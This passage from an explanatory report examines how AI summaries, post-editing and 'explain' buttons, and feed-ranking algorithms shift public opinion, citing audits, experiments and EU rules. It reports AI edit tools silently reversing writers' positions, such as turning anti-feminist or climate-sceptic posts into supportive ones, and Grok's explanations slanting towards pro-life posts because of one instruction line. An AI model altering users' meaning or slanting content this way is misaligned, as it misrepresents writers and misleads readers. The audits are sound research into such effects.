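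Proportion is harder to define, because opinions should be weighted by how many people hold them and factual claims by the quality of the evidence. For reviews, the distribution of star ratings is a usable benchmark, and Wang and colleagues propose alerting shoppers when a summary's tone departs from it. Such alerts would also discourage a shop from softening its summaries to protect sales. For a factual question, a summary that matches the balance of its sources can be misleading. Xu and colleagues' page about raw milk had as many results in favour as against, but an even-handed summary would have misrepresented the evidence if one side's results rested on much weaker research.

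Readers also need to know who wrote the words. Apple's early summaries put its software's mistakes next to the BBC's logo, and the later notice largely corrects this for news. Amazon's "Customers say" label is less satisfactory because no customer wrote the sentences below it, although a line at the end explains their source. Attribution should also let readers trace each claim to the review or article behind it. A citation that does not support its claim is worse than none, because people put a lot of trust in links they never open.

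A summary placed above the reviews is more likely to set people's first impression, but one placed below them is nearly useless to someone comparing 30 dog leashes who wants to rule most of them out quickly. It would make sense to keep summaries at the top for choices like that and to put some of the original material first for questions about health or politics. A phone's lock screen may have room for only one piece of text, and for news that should normally be the publisher's own headline.

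## AI buttons that edit or explain posts

Some AI features on social media act only when someone presses a button. LinkedIn's "enhance your post" tool rewrote a member's draft, and X's "Explain this post" has the chatbot Grok add context to someone else's post. A writer who presses the button to enhance a draft invokes the AI, but only for better wording, and may not notice if it also changes the opinion. People who read the post didn't invoke the AI at all, and they reasonably take the post as the view of the colleague whose name is on it. When a reader asks for an explanation of a post, the post's author hasn't invoked the AI, and the reader still can't tell which way its explanations usually lean.

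### Slants in edited posts

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models short texts people had written about 13 contested topics. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the ninth was GPT-5.6 Luna. The models either turned an argument into a post or improved an existing post. They had standing instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning" and received ordinary requests such as "Make the following post more engaging".

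The researchers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For each topic they trained five classifiers, which compare a text with human-written examples from both sides, and averaged the results. The measure of slant is simple:

drift = opinion score of the edited post − opinion score of the original

One person wrote, somewhat bitterly, that wanting a better world apparently made them ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. The post scored 0.70. A Llama model's version, in which the writer was "unapologetically beautiful", scored 0.97, a drift of about 0.26 (calculated from the unrounded scores).

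Drift in a single post means little. If the model were merely clumsy, its drift should cancel out over a balanced set of posts, but it did not. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted posts significantly on all six topics in the post-improving test, against atheism and in favour of everything else, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other models showed much the same pattern, apart from a few combinations of model and topic with no significant slant. Favouring both Clinton and Trump does not fit a simple left-wing bias, and part of the slant may just reflect how cheerful AI prose tends to be.

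The main analysis left out edits that reversed the writer's position, because a user would probably reject those. They were common on some topics, and very lopsided:

| Topic | Gemma: "for" became "against" | Gemma: "against" became "for" | GPT-5.6 Luna: "for" became "against" | GPT-5.6 Luna: "against" became "for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 61% | 0.9% | 19% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | 0.6% | 15% |
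| Gun control | 0.2% | 32% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Death penalty | 22% | 0.3% | 11% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma did, and several of the other models are also small, so the audit may overstate how much the best current models change a post's meaning. But people don't expect a button for improving their wording to have a one-in-five chance of reversing an anti-feminist post.

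Some of the drift could be measurement error. The classifiers matched the human labels about 87% of the time on posts, and only 82% for feminism. Random mistakes can't explain a gap as wide as 61% versus 0.4%, but a consistent mistake might. If opponents of feminism mostly write sarcastic posts, any polished and upbeat text will look more like the supporters' posts, whatever it argues. The scores moved as expected when Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, which shows that the measure responds to real slants but doesn't rule out a consistent error. Having people rate the same texts would show whether there is one.

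The published examples suggest that many of the reversals are real. One writer posted sarcastically about melting ice and tagged the post as a climate hoax, and the edited version had the hashtag "#ClimateAction". Another asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president, and the edited version praised her experience. In polishing both posts, the model seems to have removed the writer's opinion along with the sarcasm.

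### Why questioning the model is not enough

A common way to test a model for political bias is to ask for its opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement about each topic and compared the opinions in those statements with the slants in its edits. The correlation was 0.41, so a model's stated opinion accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation (0.41² ≈ 0.17) in how it slants other people's posts. The models wrote favourably about atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

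*Stance Drift* (2026), another study of how models fail to preserve people's positions, offers some possible reasons. Models sometimes mishandled arguments with several negations and sometimes mistook cautious support for opposition. They often had trouble with propositions containing words such as "ban". The study based these explanations on reading the output and did not test them, but such mistakes have little to do with the opinion a model would give if asked.

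A company therefore learns little about its edit button by asking its model about gun control and getting a balanced answer. It needs to run the button on matched sets of posts from both sides and measure how far the edits shift the meaning of each side's posts.

### What writers accept and readers infer

The audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues had no human users, so it can't show whether people would publish the slanted versions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, the British study in which writers edited only 23% of AI paragraphs, suggests that many would. Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing the AI version just to save effort.

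On scales from 0 to 100, readers who did not know about the AI rated writers with AI help as 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. The distortion was smaller when the model worked from a full paragraph, as an edit button does. It averaged 6.0 points across 20 scales when the researchers asked the model to "improve" the paragraph, compared with 10.5 when the model had only a number from the writer.

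Exaggeration pushes supporters and opponents further towards their own extremes, whereas the drift that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured favours one side over the other. An edit button could easily do both. A test that averages drift over a balanced set of posts would miss pure exaggeration, because the shifts on the two sides cancel out, so companies should report results for each side separately.

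The exaggeration was hard to correct. Warning writers that AI tends to make their opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. Generating several versions and choosing the one that a specially trained model predicted would be closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by 55%. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%, probably because the more faithful versions sounded less confident and less clear.

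That result is awkward for any voluntary standard, because a company that fixes the problem gets a less popular product. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had greatly distorted the impression of the writer, and not significant where the distortion was slight.

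### From rewriting to proofreading

LinkedIn withdrew its editing tool at the end of July 2026, after more than two years, out of concern about low-quality AI text rather than slanted opinions. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company announced the change along with a way for users to flag low-quality AI posts. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, the replacement "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice".

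Proofreading buttons need testing for changes in meaning, even though they should cause fewer than rewriting buttons do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT was released. Even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, the models changed the meaning significantly. One student had written that the benefits "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, so the student's conclusion no longer made sense.

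The models in that study also received a human expert's comments on each essay's content and grammar, so some of the changes may have been attempts to follow that advice. A proofreading button receives no such comments to justify changing the content, and its edits are easier to check. The software could mark each edit for the writer to accept or reject, as word processors have done for decades, and flag any that adds or removes a "not".

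Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of an AI model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The British finding that AI makes writers sound more extreme may differ because the models in that research started from an opinion the writer had supplied, while people in this experiment could ask for an essay without giving one. The heavy users also chose to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker views to begin with.

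### How a network could amplify a small slant

If an edit button shifts each post slightly, the damage might seem limited to that slight shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that it can grow, because people form opinions partly from each other's posts and then write new posts for the AI to edit. They adapted a standard model from sociology that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions again run from 0 to 1, and the process goes in rounds:

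1. **Innate opinion.** Each person starts with the view they hold before hearing from anyone else.
2. **Editing.** Each person posts their current opinion, and the AI alters it. The AI has a neutral point, ν, and pulls every opinion part of the way towards it. The letter m stands for how much of the original opinion it keeps, so the posted opinion is m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν.
3. **Reading.** Each person takes an average of their neighbours' edited posts, giving more weight to the neighbours who influence them most.
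4. **Updating.** The person's new opinion is λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × that average. Here λ is stubbornness: at 1 people would ignore everyone else, and at 0 they would have no view of their own.
5. **Repetition.** Everyone posts their new opinion, and the process returns to step 2.

Opinions eventually settle. The one-off slant is what the AI would add, on average, to everyone's innate opinion if people posted once and influenced nobody, which is (1 − m) × (ν − average innate opinion). The final shift in the average opinion is then:

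final shift = one-off slant × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

This formula assumes that everyone uses the AI, that all are equally stubborn, and that each person influences others as much in total as others influence them.

Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, the average opinion is 0.45 and the AI's neutral point is 0.7. The one-off slant is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The amplification factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so the final shift is about 0.08. The average opinion rises from 0.45 to 0.485 after one round, then to 0.505 and 0.516, and levels off at 0.53, which moves the population from slightly against something to slightly in favour of it.

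The shift exceeds the one-off slant because each round of editing starts from opinions that earlier rounds have already moved. Stubbornness limits this buildup. If λ were 0.6, the factor would be about 0.59 and the final shift only 0.03, less than the one-off slant. The AI acts like an extra neighbour for everyone, with an opinion fixed at 0.7, and the average can never pass the AI's neutral point.

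Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on real networks, the main one with about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links. They no longer assumed that everyone uses the AI, and they based its simulated edits on Gemma's edits to real posts. When 60% of users relied on it to edit posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off slant. That was the largest ratio across a range of settings, and it doesn't necessarily mean a large change in opinion, because the one-off slant could be tiny.

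### Doubts about the simulations

The simulations seem to assume too much use for a single button, since the chosen 60% have the AI edit every post they write. LinkedIn's then chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said of the company's writing tool that "it's not as popular as I thought it would be", according to Entrepreneur. He thought members feared a backlash for posting AI text. But Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram that AI wrote 40% of LinkedIn's long posts entirely, so many members evidently use some AI tool, whether or not it is LinkedIn's. If the popular models share the same slants, as the audit suggests they largely do, the button's popularity may not matter much.

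The model's simulated users are probably also too easy to influence. With λ at 0.3, they take 70% of their opinion from other people's posts, and opinions about abortion don't usually depend that much on what others post. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the stubbornness values rather than measuring them. They did try a range, and the shift shrank as users became more stubborn, as the formula predicts. The simulated users also hear from nobody outside the network, so news, family and events never offset the shift.

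In the model, editing a post changes what neighbours read but has no direct effect on the writer. In the Cornell autocomplete experiments, the writers' own opinions shifted too, so the model may understate the effect.

The formula is a good guide to which conditions make amplification likely, but it isn't evidence that any platform's users have changed their minds. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users. Even so, a company shouldn't dismiss a slant just because it looks small in a single post.

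### One line in X's instructions

The same researchers had an unusual opportunity to study X's explanation button, because SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, publishes many of Grok's instructions. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, all from different accounts, and sent each to Grok five times with the official instructions for "Explain this post". Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time, 1,170 in total. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

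When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers define support bias as how much more often Grok backed pro-life posts than pro-choice ones, and they estimate it at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38. Grok was also about 4 points more likely to contradict pro-choice posts.

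They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time to find the cause. Only the guideline to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" significantly increased both biases. ("Based" is internet slang for boldly unfashionable.) This guideline accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

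The comparison between pro-life and pro-choice posts is weakened because the two sets may differ in other ways. Perhaps the pro-life posts made more factual claims that Grok could find sources for. The test of the guidelines avoids this problem because it changed only the instructions. It is strong evidence about this line of the guidelines, though only for one topic and for posts from 2016. The researchers also used Grok through its API, so the live button could behave somewhat differently.

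The guideline does not mention abortion. Its writer may have had no view on the subject or never thought about it, and a colleague reading the instructions would have had no particular reason to object. To find slants like this, a company has to compare the outputs with and without each line of its prompts, because rereading the prompts won't reveal them. Here, the comparison needed only five versions of the instructions and 78 posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that such a slant is legal in the European Union.

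Questioning Grok directly could have given the opposite impression. The Decoder describes New York Times tests from July 2025, which found that small changes to the instructions had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on abortion. The audit of the button used a later version of Grok, so the model may have changed, but a company would be unwise to assume that a chatbot and a button will lean the same way because the same model powers both.

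### When AI help improves a discussion

AI can also shift a conversation in ways that many people would welcome. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, had 711 Americans discuss divisive political topics in small online chat groups. The discussions ran for four three-minute rounds, and people could change groups after every round. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested a new message each time someone in the group posted. Nobody had to ask for the suggestions, so this was an ambient feature.

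The researchers compared two sets of instructions. One told the model to reinforce the user's position, "even if it is divisive". The other gave it the positions of everyone in the group and told it to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. They measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, from −1 to 1, where higher values mean that people are sorting themselves into like-minded groups.

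With the cooperative suggestions, this measure fell by 0.135 over the session, a significant drop compared with sessions without AI. With the self-centred suggestions, the overall measure did not change significantly, but differences in opinion between groups widened faster than without AI. Only 6.4% of participants changed their position at any point, but people mostly became more willing to stay in a group with someone who disagreed.

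Huq and colleagues ran further sessions in which the screen showed the same advice to be cooperative as a standing instruction. Messages became a little friendlier, but segregation did not fall. These sessions took place about nine months after the others, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two, so this comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment. The result does fit the explanation that people find it hard to think of a gracious reply in the middle of an argument but will send one if it is already on the screen. Participants sent 96% of the suggestions they used unchanged.

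Huq and colleagues also describe earlier work with similar results. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, AI rephrasings that made political messages more polite and understanding improved the other person's view of the conversation without systematically changing anyone's position on policy. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues found that an AI mediator could write statements that brought small groups closer to agreement. Other results are more mixed. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that an AI partner's effect on attitudes towards political opponents depended on the design of the dialogue, mainly on which side people had to argue, and that an AI's presence alone was not enough.

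These benefits come from the same power to influence people that makes slant a concern, so they don't remove that concern. The cooperative suggestions were also slanted, towards politeness and compromise, and people who saw them became more positive in the messages they wrote themselves. That may be easier to defend than a slant on abortion, because the writer keeps their position and a company could announce the policy without embarrassment. But Huq and colleagues note that more contact is not always good, for instance when it exposes someone to harassment. A person arguing with an abusive stranger may not want help finding common ground, and should be able to switch it off.

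## Feed ranking on social media

Ranking changes the order in which people see posts, but not the posts themselves. Nobody reads everything in a feed, so the order determines much of what people learn from it.

### How one weight can reorder a feed

The combined score that sorts a feed is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, so the weights decide how much each kind of reaction counts. In April 2023, the algorithm at Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. With only three reactions, the formula would be:

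score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (repost weight × chance of a repost) + (reply weight × chance of a reply)

Suppose the system must sort three posts: a friend's holiday photo, a news report about the local council, and a taunt from a politician the user dislikes. A like counts as 1 point and a repost as 2. The predictions in this example are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
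|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| News report | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Politician's taunt | 3% | 2% | 8% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Lowering the weight of a reply moves the taunt from first place to last, even though the posts and predictions stay the same. An engineer who chose the higher weight may only have wanted to encourage conversation.

Companies also change how feeds rank political content. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) describes a 2021 update that explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news. A user who then saw less of it could easily have concluded that their friends had lost interest in politics.

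### The effect of position alone

Researchers studied the effect of ranking in search engines before they studied it in feeds. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which undecided voters read about candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but the order favoured one candidate or the other. Epstein and Robertson estimated that a biased order could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and called this the "search engine manipulation effect". The figure is a relative increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, so a rise from 50 people in 100 to 60 counts as 20%. Some participants were Americans judging an Australian election, which they presumably knew little about.

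The two researchers replicated the result with two colleagues in 2017. Warning people that the order was biased reduced the effect, and more detailed warnings reduced it further, but only alternating the two candidates' results eliminated it. These experiments are a poor guide to the size of any effect in a feed, because someone who looks up a candidate wants help with a decision, while someone scrolling through a feed may barely read the posts.

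In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for social media. They showed 585 people screenshots of ten posts from Reddit's page of popular content and asked them to pick one to three to read further. Different people saw the same posts in different positions. Putting a post in the lower half of the page rather than at the top cut its odds of selection by roughly 40%, but only 4.6% of participants said that position had affected their choices.

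Those answers may be accurate. Someone who reads four posts and picks the funniest has chosen by content, as 94% said they did, but may never have considered the six posts below. A post's position also didn't significantly change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was. Order seems to influence people mainly by changing which posts they read, so its effect on their opinions should depend on which posts the system puts at the top.

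### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this with real users and without X's involvement. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Of these, 76% were using X's default, an algorithmic feed that reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow. The other 24% had chosen the chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Because participants had started on different feeds, the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

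Switching on the algorithmic feed made people's views more conservative. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched had policy priorities that were 0.11 standard deviations more conservative. They were also 0.08 standard deviations more inclined to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and their views on the war in Ukraine were 0.12 standard deviations more favourable to the Kremlin. These effects are small, roughly half the size of the opinion shift in the 2023 autocomplete experiment, but they came from ordinary use of a real product. There was no detectable change in party identification or in affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

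Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. The raw figures show the asymmetry:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
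| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm looked much like people who had been using it all along. This suggests that the algorithm's effect appears within weeks and then lasts, but it isn't conclusive because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

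Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. The algorithmic feed also showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often.

People then began to follow some of the accounts the algorithm had shown them, especially those of conservative activists, which changed their chronological feeds too. Among a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could collect, people assigned to the algorithm would have seen about 60% more posts from conservative accounts on the chronological feed than people who had never left it. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, which Gauthier and colleagues think is why switching it off changed so little.

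The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test both switches on the same people. Those who switched the algorithm off had been using it for an unknown time, and nobody had measured their views before they started. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to political posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, though personality could still contribute to it. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

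The conservative slant of X's feed could have arisen without anyone at the company intending it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment by Twitter and outside academics on about two million users, published in 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment found that the algorithm already favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promotes whatever is most engaging, which in this case happened to be conservative. If he is right, the same design could favour the left in another country.

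The slant toward right-leaning content seems to have continued after 2023. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts that users follow. The algorithm increased right-leaning content by 22% for left-leaning users and by 25% for right-leaning users. It reduced left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users and did not increase it for anyone.

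### Reconciling X with the Meta experiments

Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had suggested the opposite. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feeds to chronological ones, and reported the results in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

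*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment in which researchers reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims. Garcia (2023) wrote in a commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, that the project's results "expose the limits" of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

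The X experiment suggests another interpretation. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one measures only the effect of continued ranking, not any lasting effects of earlier ranking. Facebook users in 2020 had typically had a ranked feed for years. If it had influenced whom they followed, those accounts would still have appeared in their chronological feeds, and the users' opinions might have stayed the same too.

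Experiments in which people left Facebook offer some support, because leaving also removes the followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving reduced political polarisation. In another, in 2020, leaving reduced self-reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. This evidence is indirect, because leaving a platform also changes much else about a person's day.

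The asymmetry may therefore reconcile the two sets of results, but it doesn't show that Facebook's ranking ever changed anyone's politics. The platforms differ, and an algorithm that favours neither side might have no average effect in either direction. The results for affective polarisation also need less reconciling, because switching the algorithm on or off didn't change it on X either. A direct test would give new Facebook accounts either a ranked or a chronological feed from their first day.

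### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it shows little about which posts matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their study, which *Science* published in 2025, involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024.

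Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed before it appeared. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the researchers altered the feeds for seven days. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

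People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The two results are more convincing together because they moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Either alone would be shaky, since the plausible range for the first runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey afterwards, so they probably faded quickly.

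74% of participants said they had noticed no impact of the extension on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This makes it unlikely that people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A company could probably make the same change without most users noticing. However, the question was about participants' experience of X, not whether their feelings towards the other party had changed.

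A larger experiment suggests that such effects can occur over months but may be very small. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one added news from credible sources with varied politics. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which may have weakened the effect.

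The effects on the companies' business were mixed. People spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X, so a less divisive ranking does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those who saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, so a ranking that is better for society may be a little less pleasant to use.

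### Reactions and stated preferences

People often react to posts they would rather not have seen, so a system that counts reactions can misjudge what they want. Milli and colleagues studied this problem in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

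Users rated the ranked feed slightly higher than the chronological feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The political tweets in the ranked feed expressed much more anger. Users also felt worse about the opposing party after reading tweets from the ranked feed, though the researchers asked them right after each tweet, so the effect may not last.

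Milli and colleagues tested ranking by stated preference, reordering each person's 20 or so tweets by how much the person said they wanted them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because the new ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A variant that put the less hostile tweet first when two were equally wanted reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show what a platform with millions could do.

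Replies may explain part of the gap between what people want and what they get. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein (not the Epstein who studied search engines) and colleagues compared the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 with a survey of the users' values. Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect those values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of people's interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm seemed to give replies extra weight. The politician's taunt in the earlier example fits this pattern.

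The study was observational, so it cannot show that replies caused the mismatch. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, perhaps because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats argue with it more. Similarly, in the 2026 audit with AI agents, X's algorithm increased toxic content by 80% for left-leaning users but had no significant effect on it for right-leaning ones.

X may have since improved in this respect. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, says that recommendations of such "ragebait" have fallen by an order of magnitude, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a report by Engadget. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Musk announced two changes that would make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies. Outsiders could check whether X has improved by repeating the comparison between users' values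 and their feeds.

Survey answers, like reactions, are an imperfect measure of what is good for a user. People may say in a survey that they want calm and varied news and then ignore it, and someone who argues with a politician may consider the argument worthwhile. But if people consistently say they don't want the political posts a feed puts first, the company can't treat their reactions as proof that it is serving them.

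### Honesty in a system that asserts nothing

Companies can make claims through the words they put around a ranking, though the ranking itself is not a claim. "For You" could mean that the system used predictions about the particular user, which is true. Many people will probably take it to mean that the company picked the posts for their benefit. Evidence from Milli and colleagues suggests that this second meaning was roughly fair for Twitter's feed as a whole in 2023 but misleading for its political posts.

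A label that described the ranking objective would be easier to defend than "For You". "Posts you are likely to react to" is less flattering, but someone who saw it above an infuriating post would understand why the post was there. The label might not change what people read, since disclosure seldom weakens a default much. Chan and colleagues note that early research on explanations of Facebook's feed found limited benefits, partly because the explanations were too generic.

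Users also can't tell what a ranking does from its objective alone. Twitter published its recommendation algorithm in March 2023 (*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, 2026), a few months before the X experiment began. Publication helps researchers, but no ordinary user could work out from the weights for likes and replies that the feed would contain 58% fewer posts from news organisations. An honest account of a ranking should therefore include its measured results, compared with a simple alternative such as newest first. A company could tell users how much more political, angry or one-sided the ranked feed is, and it has far better data for this than outside researchers do.

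*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) proposes feed algorithms that personalise posts and filter out harmful ones, but that users can understand about as well as a chronological feed. Predictability may be the closest a ranking can come to truthfulness. A reader who knows that a feed favours angry posts can allow for this when judging how angry other people are, much as a newspaper reader allows for the paper's politics.

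This standard should apply to well-meant changes too. If X ranked hostile posts lower for everyone, many users would be glad, but most wouldn't notice that the company was changing how they feel about political parties. X should therefore announce the policy.

### Whether a chronological option is enough

Users can check that a chronological feed is ordered as claimed, because the rule is simple, each post shows its time, and no prediction about the user affects the order. European law already gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed that does not rely on profiling them.

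The option of a chronological feed has serious weaknesses as the only remedy, though. Most people keep the default, as 76% of participants in the X experiment had done. Chronological feeds contained more posts from news organisations on X but more from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram, so they don't always leave users better informed. They also favour accounts that post often, and frequent posting is no better a sign of quality than attracting replies.

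In the X experiment, the ranked feed also influenced whom people followed, and the chronological feed then showed them those accounts. A user who switches to the chronological feed after a year may think the accounts they see are their own choices, when the algorithm suggested many of them.

Platforms could ask people to choose a feed when they open an account, before the ranking has had any influence. When existing users switch to a chronological feed, the platform could show them a list of the accounts they followed after the algorithm recommended them, with a button to unfollow each one. Unfollowing would be optional, and many people would probably keep most of the accounts.

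## What European law requires of unnoticed influence

The right to a feed that does not rely on profiling comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law on online platforms. The EU's AI Act, which also bears on ambient features, bans some kinds of influence that people do not notice.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages, and an amending law has changed some of the dates. The amendment was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the amendment gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of generative systems that were on the market before August. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*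 that the amendment also postponed the rules for one group of high-risk systems by more than a year.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a): ban on harmful manipulation | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50: telling people about AI and marking its output | Applies since August 2026, and since 2 December for marking by older systems |
| AI Act, Annex III: high-risk systems, including those meant to influence elections | Postponed to December 2027 |
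| Digital Services Act | Applies in full since February 2024 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Not law |

### The ban on manipulation

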